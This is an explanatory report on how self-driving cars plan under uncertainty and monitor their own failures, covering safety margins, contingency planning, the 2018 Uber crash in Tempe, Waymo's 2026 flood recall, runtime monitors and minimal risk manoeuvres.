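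For a single object, the constraint often reduces to a safety margin. Suppose the car is about to pass a cyclist, and the error in the cyclist's estimated sideways position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The planned gap must then be at least z × σ, where z depends on ε.

| Permitted risk | z | Gap if σ = 0.3 m | Gap if σ = 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
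| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1.4 m | 2.9 m |

When uncertainty about a cyclist doubles, the car has to leave twice the gap when passing. If the lane is too narrow for that, the car has to slow down and wait behind the cyclist. Its behaviour therefore changes smoothly with the uncertainty, without a separate alarm.

The method has some weaknesses. Risks add up over a trip, so a car that accepts a 1% risk at each of 100 independent passes has a 63% chance of at least one collision. The margin for very small risks also depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where real errors are often more common than the curve predicts. And unless engineers set a separate ε for each kind of collision, the method allows the same probability of injuring a cyclist as of scratching a cone.

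### Planning for the worst plausible case

Worst-case planning uses reachable sets instead of probabilities. The software computes a reachable set for each of the other road users, containing every position that road user could get to within a given time.

Suppose a car 30 metres ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After two seconds, it could have stopped 6 metres further on or travelled 26 metres. Its reachable set therefore runs from 36 to 56 metres ahead of our car's present position, and a safe plan must avoid that whole stretch.

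The same method works for road users that the sensors can't detect. The planner assumes that any hidden stretch of road might contain a vehicle moving at any permitted speed. As the sensors confirm that parts of the road are empty, the planner can rule out some of these possible vehicles, because a vehicle can't be somewhere it hasn't had time to reach.

The car should plan only for worst cases that are plausible, because no two-way road would be safe if any oncoming car might swerve across the centre line at any moment. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, therefore assume that other road users obey traffic rules. Their guarantee against collisions doesn't hold if somebody breaks those rules or if the car fails to detect something in its line of sight. If the car misses a pedestrian in plain view, it computes no reachable set for them and so doesn't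 plan for where they might go. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden too, but that would help only with errors near the edges.

### Keeping a safe option open

A driver who approaches a blind crossing slows down, looks, and then either speeds up or stops. Contingency planning lets a car do the same. The planner chooses one first move that suits every outcome it is considering, and plans a separate branch to follow it for each. The car commits to a branch only when it has more information.

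Zheng and colleagues contrast this with reactive planning, in which the car follows its normal plan until it detects the problem and then switches to a fallback. Reactive planning suits faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor, which the car can often identify quickly. It works less well when the car is unsure what other people intend. The car may not know whether a neighbouring driver will cut in until the driver commits, and waiting to find out may use up the distance it needs to brake.

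The planner that Nyberg and colleagues built repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. It samples many possible speed profiles and extends them in stages, to five seconds ahead.
2. It rejects any profile that would hit a visible road user on the most likely forecast. This is the "hope" part of the title.
3. It also rejects any profile from which the car could no longer brake safely in the worst case. This is the "prepare" part.
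4. It follows the cheapest profile that remains. If none does, the car carries out the emergency stop that it checked in the previous cycle.

The guarantee depends on the last step. Each plan already includes a safe way out, so the car always has one if a search fails, provided that the car started in a safe state and the assumptions about other road users hold.

### A crossing behind a parked van

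Suppose that a van hides a pedestrian crossing until the car is 15 metres away. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance at speed v is

distance = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 6)

with v in metres per second. The table shows what happens if somebody is standing in the car's path when the crossing comes into view.

| Speed at 15 m | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
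| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | Hits the person at about 35 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | Hits the person at about 11 km/h |
| 38 km/h | 14.6 m | Stops just in time |
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | Stops 5 m short |

With a planner that ignores hidden people, the car arrives at 50 km/h. With a contingency planner, it starts slowing about 42 metres before the crossing and reaches the 15-metre point at 38 km/h, which is slow enough that it can still stop. If the crossing is empty, the car speeds up again, having lost about 0.9 seconds.

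Nyberg and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which a car approaches the crest of a hill at about 50 km/h and its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. One planner considered only visible objects and could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a hidden vehicle would leave no room to stop, prevented the collision. But the filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, even when the road was empty. The car then accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again. The contingency planner slowed down early and never needed the filter.

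The simulation covered one lane and assumed perfect perception, so it shows how the planners differ but not how often each would prevent a crash in traffic. Nyberg and colleagues cite three real collisions in 2023 and 2024 between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden behind a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. The collisions caused only minor injuries, and the reports do not identify who was at fault.

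### Uncertainty that makes no difference

A car is always uncertain about many things, and most of them don't affect what it should do. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a car should spend effort on a doubt only if resolving it could improve the plan. Their argument applies the decision-based view of uncertainty proposed by Bickford Smith and colleagues to driving.

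Suppose the object in the earlier paper bag example is equally likely to be a paper bag or something solid. Driving on does no harm if it is a bag and 100 units of harm if it is solid.

| Situation | Best choice without knowing | Expected cost | Expected cost if the car knew | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the verge | Drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the lane, next lane empty | Change lanes (cost 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
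| In the lane, lorry alongside | Brake hard (cost 20) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The uncertainty about the object is the same in every row, but identifying it would be ten times as valuable when a lorry is alongside as when the next lane is empty.

Chen and colleagues use this idea to decide when a car should consult a large vision-language model in the cloud. Their system, SIGMA, creates several plausible versions of the scene, varying what an object is and exactly where it is. It runs the planner on each version and estimates how much better the plan would score if the car knew which version was true. In the CARLA driving simulator, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary calls to the cloud as a system that called at fixed intervals. It also raised the share of completed trips by more than 6% and cut trip times by up to 26.2% when obstacles were moving.

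The calculation covers only the versions of the scene that the software generates. If perception has missed a row of cones altogether, every version may show an open lane, and the estimated value of more information will be zero. SIGMA can therefore help a car prioritize the uncertainties it has already identified, but it doesn't replace detectors for unfamiliar things.

### Carrying doubt into a learned planner

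An end-to-end system has no list of objects around which engineers can draw margins, so uncertainty has to enter in another way. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, put it into a map of where the car can drive. Their network uses only cameras and produces a view of the road from above. For each pixel it predicts class scores and a variance for each score, and it samples from these to get an average probability p that the pixel is drivable. It then computes the entropy H of that probability and a safety score:

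S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

The score is close to p when H is near 0 and approaches a neutral 0.5 as H nears 1. A pixel with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, but one with p = 0.90 scores only 0.71. Each candidate path gets the score of its worst pixel, so one doubtful patch can rule out an otherwise clear path. The system discards paths that cross pixels it classifies as undrivable.

The formula changes how heavily the safety score counts against the planner's other preferences. It never changes which of two paths has the better safety score, because H depends only on p, and S always rises with p. The predicted variances matter earlier, when they pull p towards the middle for pixels the cameras show poorly.

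Ryu and colleagues tested SUPER-AD on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes in which a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds. The score multiplies a collision measure and a measure of staying on the drivable area by a weighted average that includes progress and comfort. On the main test set, SUPER-AD scored 87.7, slightly below the 88.3 of the best rival, which also had lidar. On a selection of hard scenes, using a later version of the score with more rules, SUPER-AD scored 69.7, compared with 66.2 for DiffusionDrive, the system its planner is based on, and 89.7 for human drivers.

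Uncertainty accounted for only part of that gain. The camera network alone scored 59.7 on the hard scenes. Adding the drivability map without uncertainty raised the score to 66.6, and including uncertainty raised it to 69.2. The map itself therefore helped more than its uncertainty estimates, though the extra 2.6 points are still useful. The variance is aleatoric, so it is a poor guide to unfamiliar objects.

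*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner's uncertainty to adjust the planner while the car is driving. It starts with Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths. Centaur takes 100 of these, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. The entropy of the five totals is high when the planner scores several directions about equally. Centaur then makes one small change to the network's weights to reduce that entropy, using the average of the changes computed from the four previous frames.

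On NAVSIM's main test, the adjustment raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. On navsafe, a set of 229 difficult moments that Sima and colleagues selected, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. Scores for roundabouts and bad weather improved a lot, but the score for yielding, for instance to pedestrians, fell from 71.6 to 59.3. That drop is worrying, although it could be chance because there were only 11 yielding scenes.

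Centaur responds to doubt by adjusting the planner's weights during the drive to make it more decisive, which is nearly the opposite of slowing down. The adjustment adds no new information about the road. It helps when one path scores well but neighbouring paths score poorly, because the high score is probably a mistake. In one example from Sima and colleagues, the planner was confidently wrong from the start and the adjustment could not correct it. Changing the weights during a drive would also make the system harder to approve, since the network on the road would no longer be exactly the one engineers had tested.

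Neither benchmark result shows how a car would behave over a whole trip, because the benchmark scores the planner's proposed path without other drivers reacting to it.

### The cost of too much caution

Sima and colleagues also tested the alternative of replacing the planner's path with a very cautious one whenever entropy exceeds a threshold. The car then hardly moved, so it had fewer collisions but would be of little use as a taxi. The collision measure improved from 98.4 to 99.7, where 100 is perfect, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2 and the overall score from 90.3 to 64.2.

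The threshold was part of the problem. In a separate test, the same entropy measure identified 62.8% of the planner's failures with an overall accuracy of 73.6%. Failures made up 15.6% of the cases, so these figures imply a false alarm in about 24% of the harmless ones. Yet the threshold of 0.8 is also higher than the entropy of an even split between two directions, which is 0.69 on the same scale. A planner torn equally between left and right would not set off the alarm. (The test results also don't fit together well. Alarms in about 30% of cases can't explain a 90% drop in progress, so the cautious path probably took over more often in the driving test.)

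Needless braking also endangers and delays other people, so engineers whose car brakes for nothing many times a day have a strong reason to make it less sensitive. Uber's engineers did this, which contributed to the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car.

### Tempe: six seconds of changing labels

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, on a mapped route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

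| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
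| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time and kept tracking her until the crash. The failure came from how the software used the labels. Each time her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history it had no measure of an object's movement, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If an object in a traffic lane stayed labelled as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software predicted that it would travel along the lane. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

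Her positions alone would have shown somebody moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. The car needed to know where she was going, but the software discarded the evidence about that each time it changed her label. It didn't need the correct label to decide, because the car should not hit a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object either. The repeated changes were also a sign of high uncertainty, but no component used them to slow the car.

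When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second, a delay called action suppression, whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking very abruptly. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down at her phone for most of the last seconds before impact.

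After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision entirely. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds show that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency, and that it covered almost 19 of those metres during the delay. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even without the delay the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

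Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision by braking enough to give her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. A car that is allowed to brake hard only when it can avoid a crash will do more harm in the crashes it can't avoid, because it will hit people at higher speeds.

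The NTSB concluded that this rule had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes and brakes as hard as its limit allows even when braking can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

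### A flooded road: slowing down when the car should have stopped

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

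Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying that on higher-speed roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. In Tempe the software did not recognise the danger until the last moment, while in San Antonio it detected the danger but responded too weakly.

Slowing down works well when the harm depends mostly on speed, as it does with a hidden pedestrian, but deep water can carry a car away at any speed. An example with made-up harm scores shows why driving on slowly, instead of stopping or keeping normal speed, can be a bad choice when there may be deep water ahead.

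| Action | Cost if shallow | Cost if deep | Expected cost at a 10% chance of deep water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through at normal speed | 5 | 1,000 | 104.5 |
| Slow down and drive through | 1 | 900 | 90.9 |
| Stop and find another route | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With these figures, stopping is better than driving through slowly unless the chance of deep water is below about 2%. A planner that responds to doubt only by slowing down can't make this choice correctly, however well the car estimates the water's depth.

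Slowing down was still a sensible first move, because it gave the car more time to examine the water and left it able to stop. Under a contingency plan, the car would have stopped at the water's edge if it still could not tell how deep the water was. More time may not reveal the depth, because a camera image shows the surface of the water and not the road underneath.

Waymo left the cause field on the form blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the chance of deep water or gave too little weight to the harm. The danger of stopping in a lane, which is greater on a fast road, may also have played a part. A planner that accounts for this danger will require a higher probability of deep water before it stops on a fast road. That would fit a defect limited to higher-speed roads, but Waymo has not confirmed this explanation.

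Waymo's interim weather limits and map changes keep its cars away from roads that may flood, so these measures do not depend on the car responding correctly when it reaches water. Waymo told UPI that it was working on additional software safeguards (Miami Herald, 2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

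Keeping cars away from floods depends on good forecasts and early decisions. Before a storm reached the Bay Area on November 18, Waymo tracked it and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Some of the remaining cars still got stuck, and one blocked a flooded junction. Several caused traffic jams because they could not get through the flooded streets, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

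## Do the warnings come before the failure?

A runtime monitor watches the driving software and raises an alarm when the software may be failing. The alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to respond, and a monitor that is good at spotting odd images may be bad at giving early warning. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a score for how unusual the camera images were could predict failures by VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. They used real recordings from nuScenes and counted a plan as a failure if it was more than two metres on average from the human driver's path, or if it would have hit a road user that the human driver avoided. The score had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

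### A driver, a checker and a backup

Many monitors belong to a three-part design, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes as doer, checker and fallback. The doer is the complex driving software. The checker approves or rejects what the doer proposes. After a rejection, the car switches to the fallback, such as a controlled stop. Engineers can't test a large neural network in every situation, but they may be able to verify a short program that checks whether a path crosses an occupied space. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the aim is often to reduce how much trust the machine-learned part needs.

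The design adds safety only if the checker detects the doer's mistakes in time and has the authority to act. *AutoAgent0* describes a simulated drive in which the checker lacked enough authority. The checker, which was based on safe-distance rules, requested braking because animals were crossing the road. But the software chose between plans by score, and the driving model's plan scored higher. The car kept going, and later braking did not prevent a collision.

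The fallback also has to be safer than carrying on, and an emergency stop in a fast lane may not be. The car needs a rule for when the doer may drive again. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor for incorrect behaviour and another for unfamiliar scenes. The automated system gets control back only after a safety operator confirms that the problem is over.

### When both parts have the same blind spot

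Suppose that the doer misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the doer's misses happen in low sun, which blinds the checker's camera too. The checker then misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9% of the doer's misses

| | Share of the doer's misses that the checker also misses | Hazards missed by both |
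|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Shared blind spot in low sun | 10.9% | 1 in 92,000 |
| Same blind spot, checker ten times better elsewhere | 10.1% | 1 in 99,000 |

Because of the shared blind spot, the pair misses about 11 times as many hazards as a calculation assuming independent failures predicts. Making the checker ten times better everywhere else hardly helps. Testing the checker alone would not reveal the problem, because the doer's low-sun misses make up only 1 in 100,000 hazards and the checker's measured miss rate would still be about 1%.

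*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists several ways such a design can fail, including a shared GPS signal and sensors that perform poorly in the same situations. It also warns that a monitor can go out of date as the sensors or the surroundings change. Running three copies of the same software and taking a vote protects against a broken processor, but if one copy misreads a cone, the others will too.

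*AutoAgent0* gives a rough measure of how much a checker depends on its own view of the scene. When its rule-based checker also got evidence from extra detectors and from comparing camera with lidar, collisions fell from about 0.10 to 0.05 per route, and the share of successful routes rose from 60% to 74%. Better evidence therefore reduced both missed hazards and needless interventions. Perception was still the main limit, since giving the full system the simulator's perfect record of the scene raised its success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%.

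### How early is early enough?

A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle at 120 metres, the car can travel another 45 metres before it must brake, which gives the software and brakes 1.5 seconds to respond. If they take one second longer, the car hits the obstacle at about 68 km/h.

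The same calculation gives the shortest useful warning, measured back from the moment when the car would hit a stationary obstacle at its current speed v:

warning needed = delay + v / (2 × braking rate)

| Delay between alarm and braking | Warning needed at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | Warning needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1 s | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| 4.7 s | 5.8 s | 7.2 s |

The last row is the median time Claude Opus 5 took to answer one request in *AutoAgent0*'s tests. A model that slow can help a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but it can't be used to decide whether to brake.

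Uber's car in Tempe recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for it to stop. By the NTSB's figures, it would have needed about 1.1 seconds of warning even if the brakes had worked instantly, and Uber's programmed one-second delay raised that to 2.1 seconds.

Requiring several alarms in a row filters out false ones, but it also uses up warning time and can suppress a real alarm. In *AutoAgent0*, the car slowed down only after its uncertainty monitor gave a warning in three consecutive updates. In one simulated drive the warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

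### Predicting failures on a simulated track

SelfOracle (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to predict driving failures as they develop. It raises an alarm when an autoencoder trained on normal driving reconstructs the camera image badly, and it uses no information from inside the network that drives the car.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared it with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which measure how much repeated predictions differ. The car ran at 30 mph on a closed track in the Udacity simulator. It was steered by DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that keeps a car in its lane using one camera. The network was trained on about 32,000 images of sunny driving. The test set had 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some occurred in darkness, rain, fog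 or snow, and others in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately used badly trained networks.

The researchers set each alarm threshold using scores from normal laps in sunny weather, then checked whether the alarm went off about one, two or three seconds before each failure.

| Method | Caught 1 s before | Caught 2 s before | Caught 3 s before | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
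|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

A car at 30 mph with a half-second delay needs 1.6 seconds of warning, so the two-second column matters most. The five-network ensemble caught 97% of failures two seconds ahead, and SelfOracle caught 79%. Dropout caught nearly as many as the ensemble, but most of its alarms were false.

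SelfOracle was weaker at catching failures caused by bad driving networks. It caught 95% of failures in the most extreme weather, averaged over the three warning times, but only 57% of those in sunshine, where the images looked normal and the driving network was at fault. The ensemble of five networks caught 92% of the sunshine failures. This is good evidence that disagreement between networks can signal failures that image novelty doesn't.

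The percentages are probably too optimistic, though. Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that gave it the best results on these same failures. They also appear to have scored recordings of earlier simulated drives, so no alarm changed what the car did. The networks in the ensemble were not the ones driving when the car left the track.

Failures were also very common in the test, with several per lap on average. The ensembles' threshold allows a false alarm in 0.1% of normal one-second periods, or 3.6 an hour on an ordinary drive. If the car made one serious error every 1,000 hours, even a monitor that caught every error would, at that rate, raise 3,600 false alarms for each correct alarm.

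The low computing requirements are also specific to DAVE-2. Each copy takes up only 4.7 megabytes, so fifty fit easily in a desktop computer's memory. A modern planner is far larger, and running five copies of one takes a lot of computing power.

### Newer planners and real recordings

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with larger planners on nuScenes. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within a metre of another road user's actual position, as about 8% of plans would have. The paper's monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network trained on past collisions. Its inputs are the planner's internal description of the scene and the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. A simpler rule only checks whether those paths come too close.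 The deep ensemble applies that rule to each of five retrained planners and takes a vote.

| Monitor | AUROC, UniAD planner | Correct alarms, UniAD | AUROC, VAD planner | Correct alarms, VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simple rule | 0.79 | 58% | 0.72 | 28% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.82 | 59% | 0.70 | 21% |
| RiskMonitor | 0.90 | 63% | 0.91 | 47% |

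The "correct alarms" columns use a threshold at which the monitor catches half of the collisions. Ensembles beat dropout again, but on VAD they did no better than the simple rule. Even RiskMonitor is far from ready to control the brakes. On UniAD, it would raise about 24 false alarms per 1,000 plans while missing half of the collisions. At nuScenes's rate of two labelled moments per second, that is roughly 170 false alarms an hour.

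Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from real recordings. When the car stopped every time RiskMonitor predicted a collision, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, so the alarms often came early enough to prevent a collision. But the simulator contains only dangerous scenarios, so the test gives little idea of how often the car would stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

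Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internal features. A small network that used VAD's internal features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.84. Another that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.90, and adding the internal features did not improve that score. A monitor that doesn't need those features is easier for engineers to keep separate from the planner.

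They also found that high scores can be misleading. Monitors predicted whether the planned heading would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees with an AUROC of about 0.92. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. For the most important failures, plans that came within a metre of another road user, the AUROC was only about 0.70.

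Other recent results are just as mixed. *Argus* (2025), which checks planned paths for hazards and takes control when it finds one, prevented 64% of violations across three end-to-end planners. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors for driving models that reason in words. A monitor that checked for at least two seconds of headway caught 4 of 9 unsafe plans and raised false alarms on 33 of 91 safe ones. The paper's own lane-aware monitors still raised 18 to 38 false alarms.

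Failure prediction may be more useful before release, where a false alarm wastes only computing time. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) used forecasts of near misses to choose which simulated situations to explore further. This method found 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor did, and more than twice as many as random testing.

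### REDOUBT: checking the scene and the plan

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a check for unfamiliar scenes with a check for risky plans. It classes a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the planner's uncertainty is low. This is meant to catch both low-uncertainty plans in unfamiliar scenes and high-uncertainty plans in familiar ones, such as a left turn through dense traffic.

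The scene check uses flow matching. The planner turns each scene into a list of numbers, z. During training, a network learns a velocity field u that gradually moves random points from a simple known distribution until they are distributed like the familiar scenes. To judge a new scene, the software runs the flow backwards to find the scene's starting point, z₀:

log p(z) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ ∇·u dt

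The first term measures how likely that starting point was. The second corrects for how far the flow spread the points apart. For example, if the flow doubled every distance along one dimension, the density would halve. A low result means the scene is unfamiliar.

The plan check starts by covering the car with circles of radius R. At each step along the planned path, it measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle and adds a penalty:

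collision penalty = max(0, e^(R − d) − 1)

With R = 1 metre, the penalty is 0 at a distance of 1 metre, 0.65 at half a metre and 1.72 at zero. A similar penalty for the edge of the road rises linearly. Wang and colleagues call the average an energy score. They train a network to predict whether this score will exceed a limit, and combine that prediction with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

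REDOUBT was tested with four planners on nuPlan, a large set of real driving scenarios that a simulator can replay. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, the AUROC was 0.82 for unfamiliar scenes, 0.76 for collisions that were the car's fault and 0.79 for leaving the road. All three scores were higher than those of the earlier methods in the comparison. The false-alarm rates were still very high. A threshold that caught 95% of the at-fault collisions also flagged 58% of the scenarios without one.

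The two checks together caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenarios, compared with 65.7% for the better of two older methods. But Wang and colleagues counted every rare type of scenario as potentially unsafe, including those the planner drove through without a violation. Familiar scenarios in which the planner committed a violation are the hardest to catch, and they contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for the combined system, which matters because a monitor that flagged every scenario would catch 100% of the unsafe ones.

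REDOUBT adds 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan, so it is fast enough for a car. Its results don't include how long before a violation it raised the alarm. As Xiong and colleagues point out, it also assumes that its list of objects and lanes is correct, so it can't be relied on to catch perception errors.

### How far do simulator results carry over?

A failure that happens in one simulator doesn't always happen in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a driving model that left its lane at a sharp left turn followed by a sharp right in two simulators, including Udacity, but stayed in its lane in others. So a monitor's score in one simulator is weak evidence of how well it would work on a real street.

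The ranking of methods seems to carry over between tests better than their accuracy does. Ensembles beat dropout both on the Udacity track and on UniAD's plans from real recordings. But on the track, the 50-network ensemble caught almost every failure with very few false alarms, while on the recordings, about 40% of the ensemble's alarms were false when it caught only half of the collisions. On roads, traffic would probably still make failures harder to predict, and failures would probably be much rarer than in any of these tests.

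Tests that use real recordings, such as NAVSIM, don't change in response to what the planner chooses. They therefore can't show whether the planner would have corrected a dangerous-looking plan half a second later, or whether a small error would have grown into a crash.

### What companies could measure on real roads

There is little published evidence from real roads. Advani and colleagues cite two studies by Kuhn and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, that predicted disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a person takes over. One used the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects, and the other used the vehicle's planned paths. Disengagements are only a rough measure of failure, because safety drivers sometimes take over when the car would have coped.

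The same problem affects any monitor that can act. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad say that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation, and that the answer depends on the model they use. They cite earlier work that did this with public-road data from automated cars. They also cite the Safety Pilot, a US field trial of warning systems for human drivers, in which analysts used video and vehicle data to classify alerts as valid, false or missed.

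Robotaxi companies should have enough data to do the same for their own monitors. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of the doer's serious errors, a company would need about 300 such errors, all caught by the checker. If the doer made one every 100,000 kilometres, collecting 300 would take 30 million kilometres of driving. Waymo's cars have driven more than ten times that distance. Yet none of the companies appears to have published how often its onboard monitors raise alarms, how many failures they miss or how much warning they give.

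A total count of failures would not be enough to judge a checker, because it combines false alarms with misses. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 checks with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", it could also describe four false alarms or four misses. They show that even an analyst who tries to be cautious with such data can dangerously overestimate the checker's reliability.

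## What does the car do when it cannot safely continue?

When a self-driving car can no longer drive as intended and nobody is ready to take over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is a planned sequence of steering and braking that should end in the minimal risk condition, usually a stop with the hazard lights on.

The term "minimal risk" is misleading because the stop only has to lower the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

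Zheng and colleagues give a formal version. If x_k is the car's state (its position, speed and so on) at step k, a fallback plan is valid when there is some finite step K for which

x_k is safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and x_k is a minimal risk condition for every k ≥ K

The car must reach a stop safely and within a limited time, then remain safe while stopped. Safety while stopped is hard to ensure on a real road. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a stop on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes, and recommends ending the stop as quickly as possible.

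### From a slower trip to an emergency stop

The car's options range from finishing the trip slowly to braking as hard as it can. The gentler options usually leave the car in a better place, but they need more of its equipment to keep working for longer.

| Action | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at reduced speed | Sensing in all directions, at a range that suits the lower speed; normal steering and braking, with backups; power for the whole trip | A second fault, or a faster vehicle hitting the car from behind |
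| Leave at the next exit | Sensing ahead and to the side; a position accurate enough to find the exit; normal steering and braking; power for several minutes | Minutes of driving with a known fault, or a closed exit |
| Pull over | A view of the roadside and of traffic behind; accurate steering; gentle braking; power for perhaps 20 seconds | Hitting a cyclist or pedestrian at the roadside, then standing close to traffic |
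| Stop in lane | A view ahead or a path checked beforehand; enough steering to stay in lane; one working brake system; power for a few seconds | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
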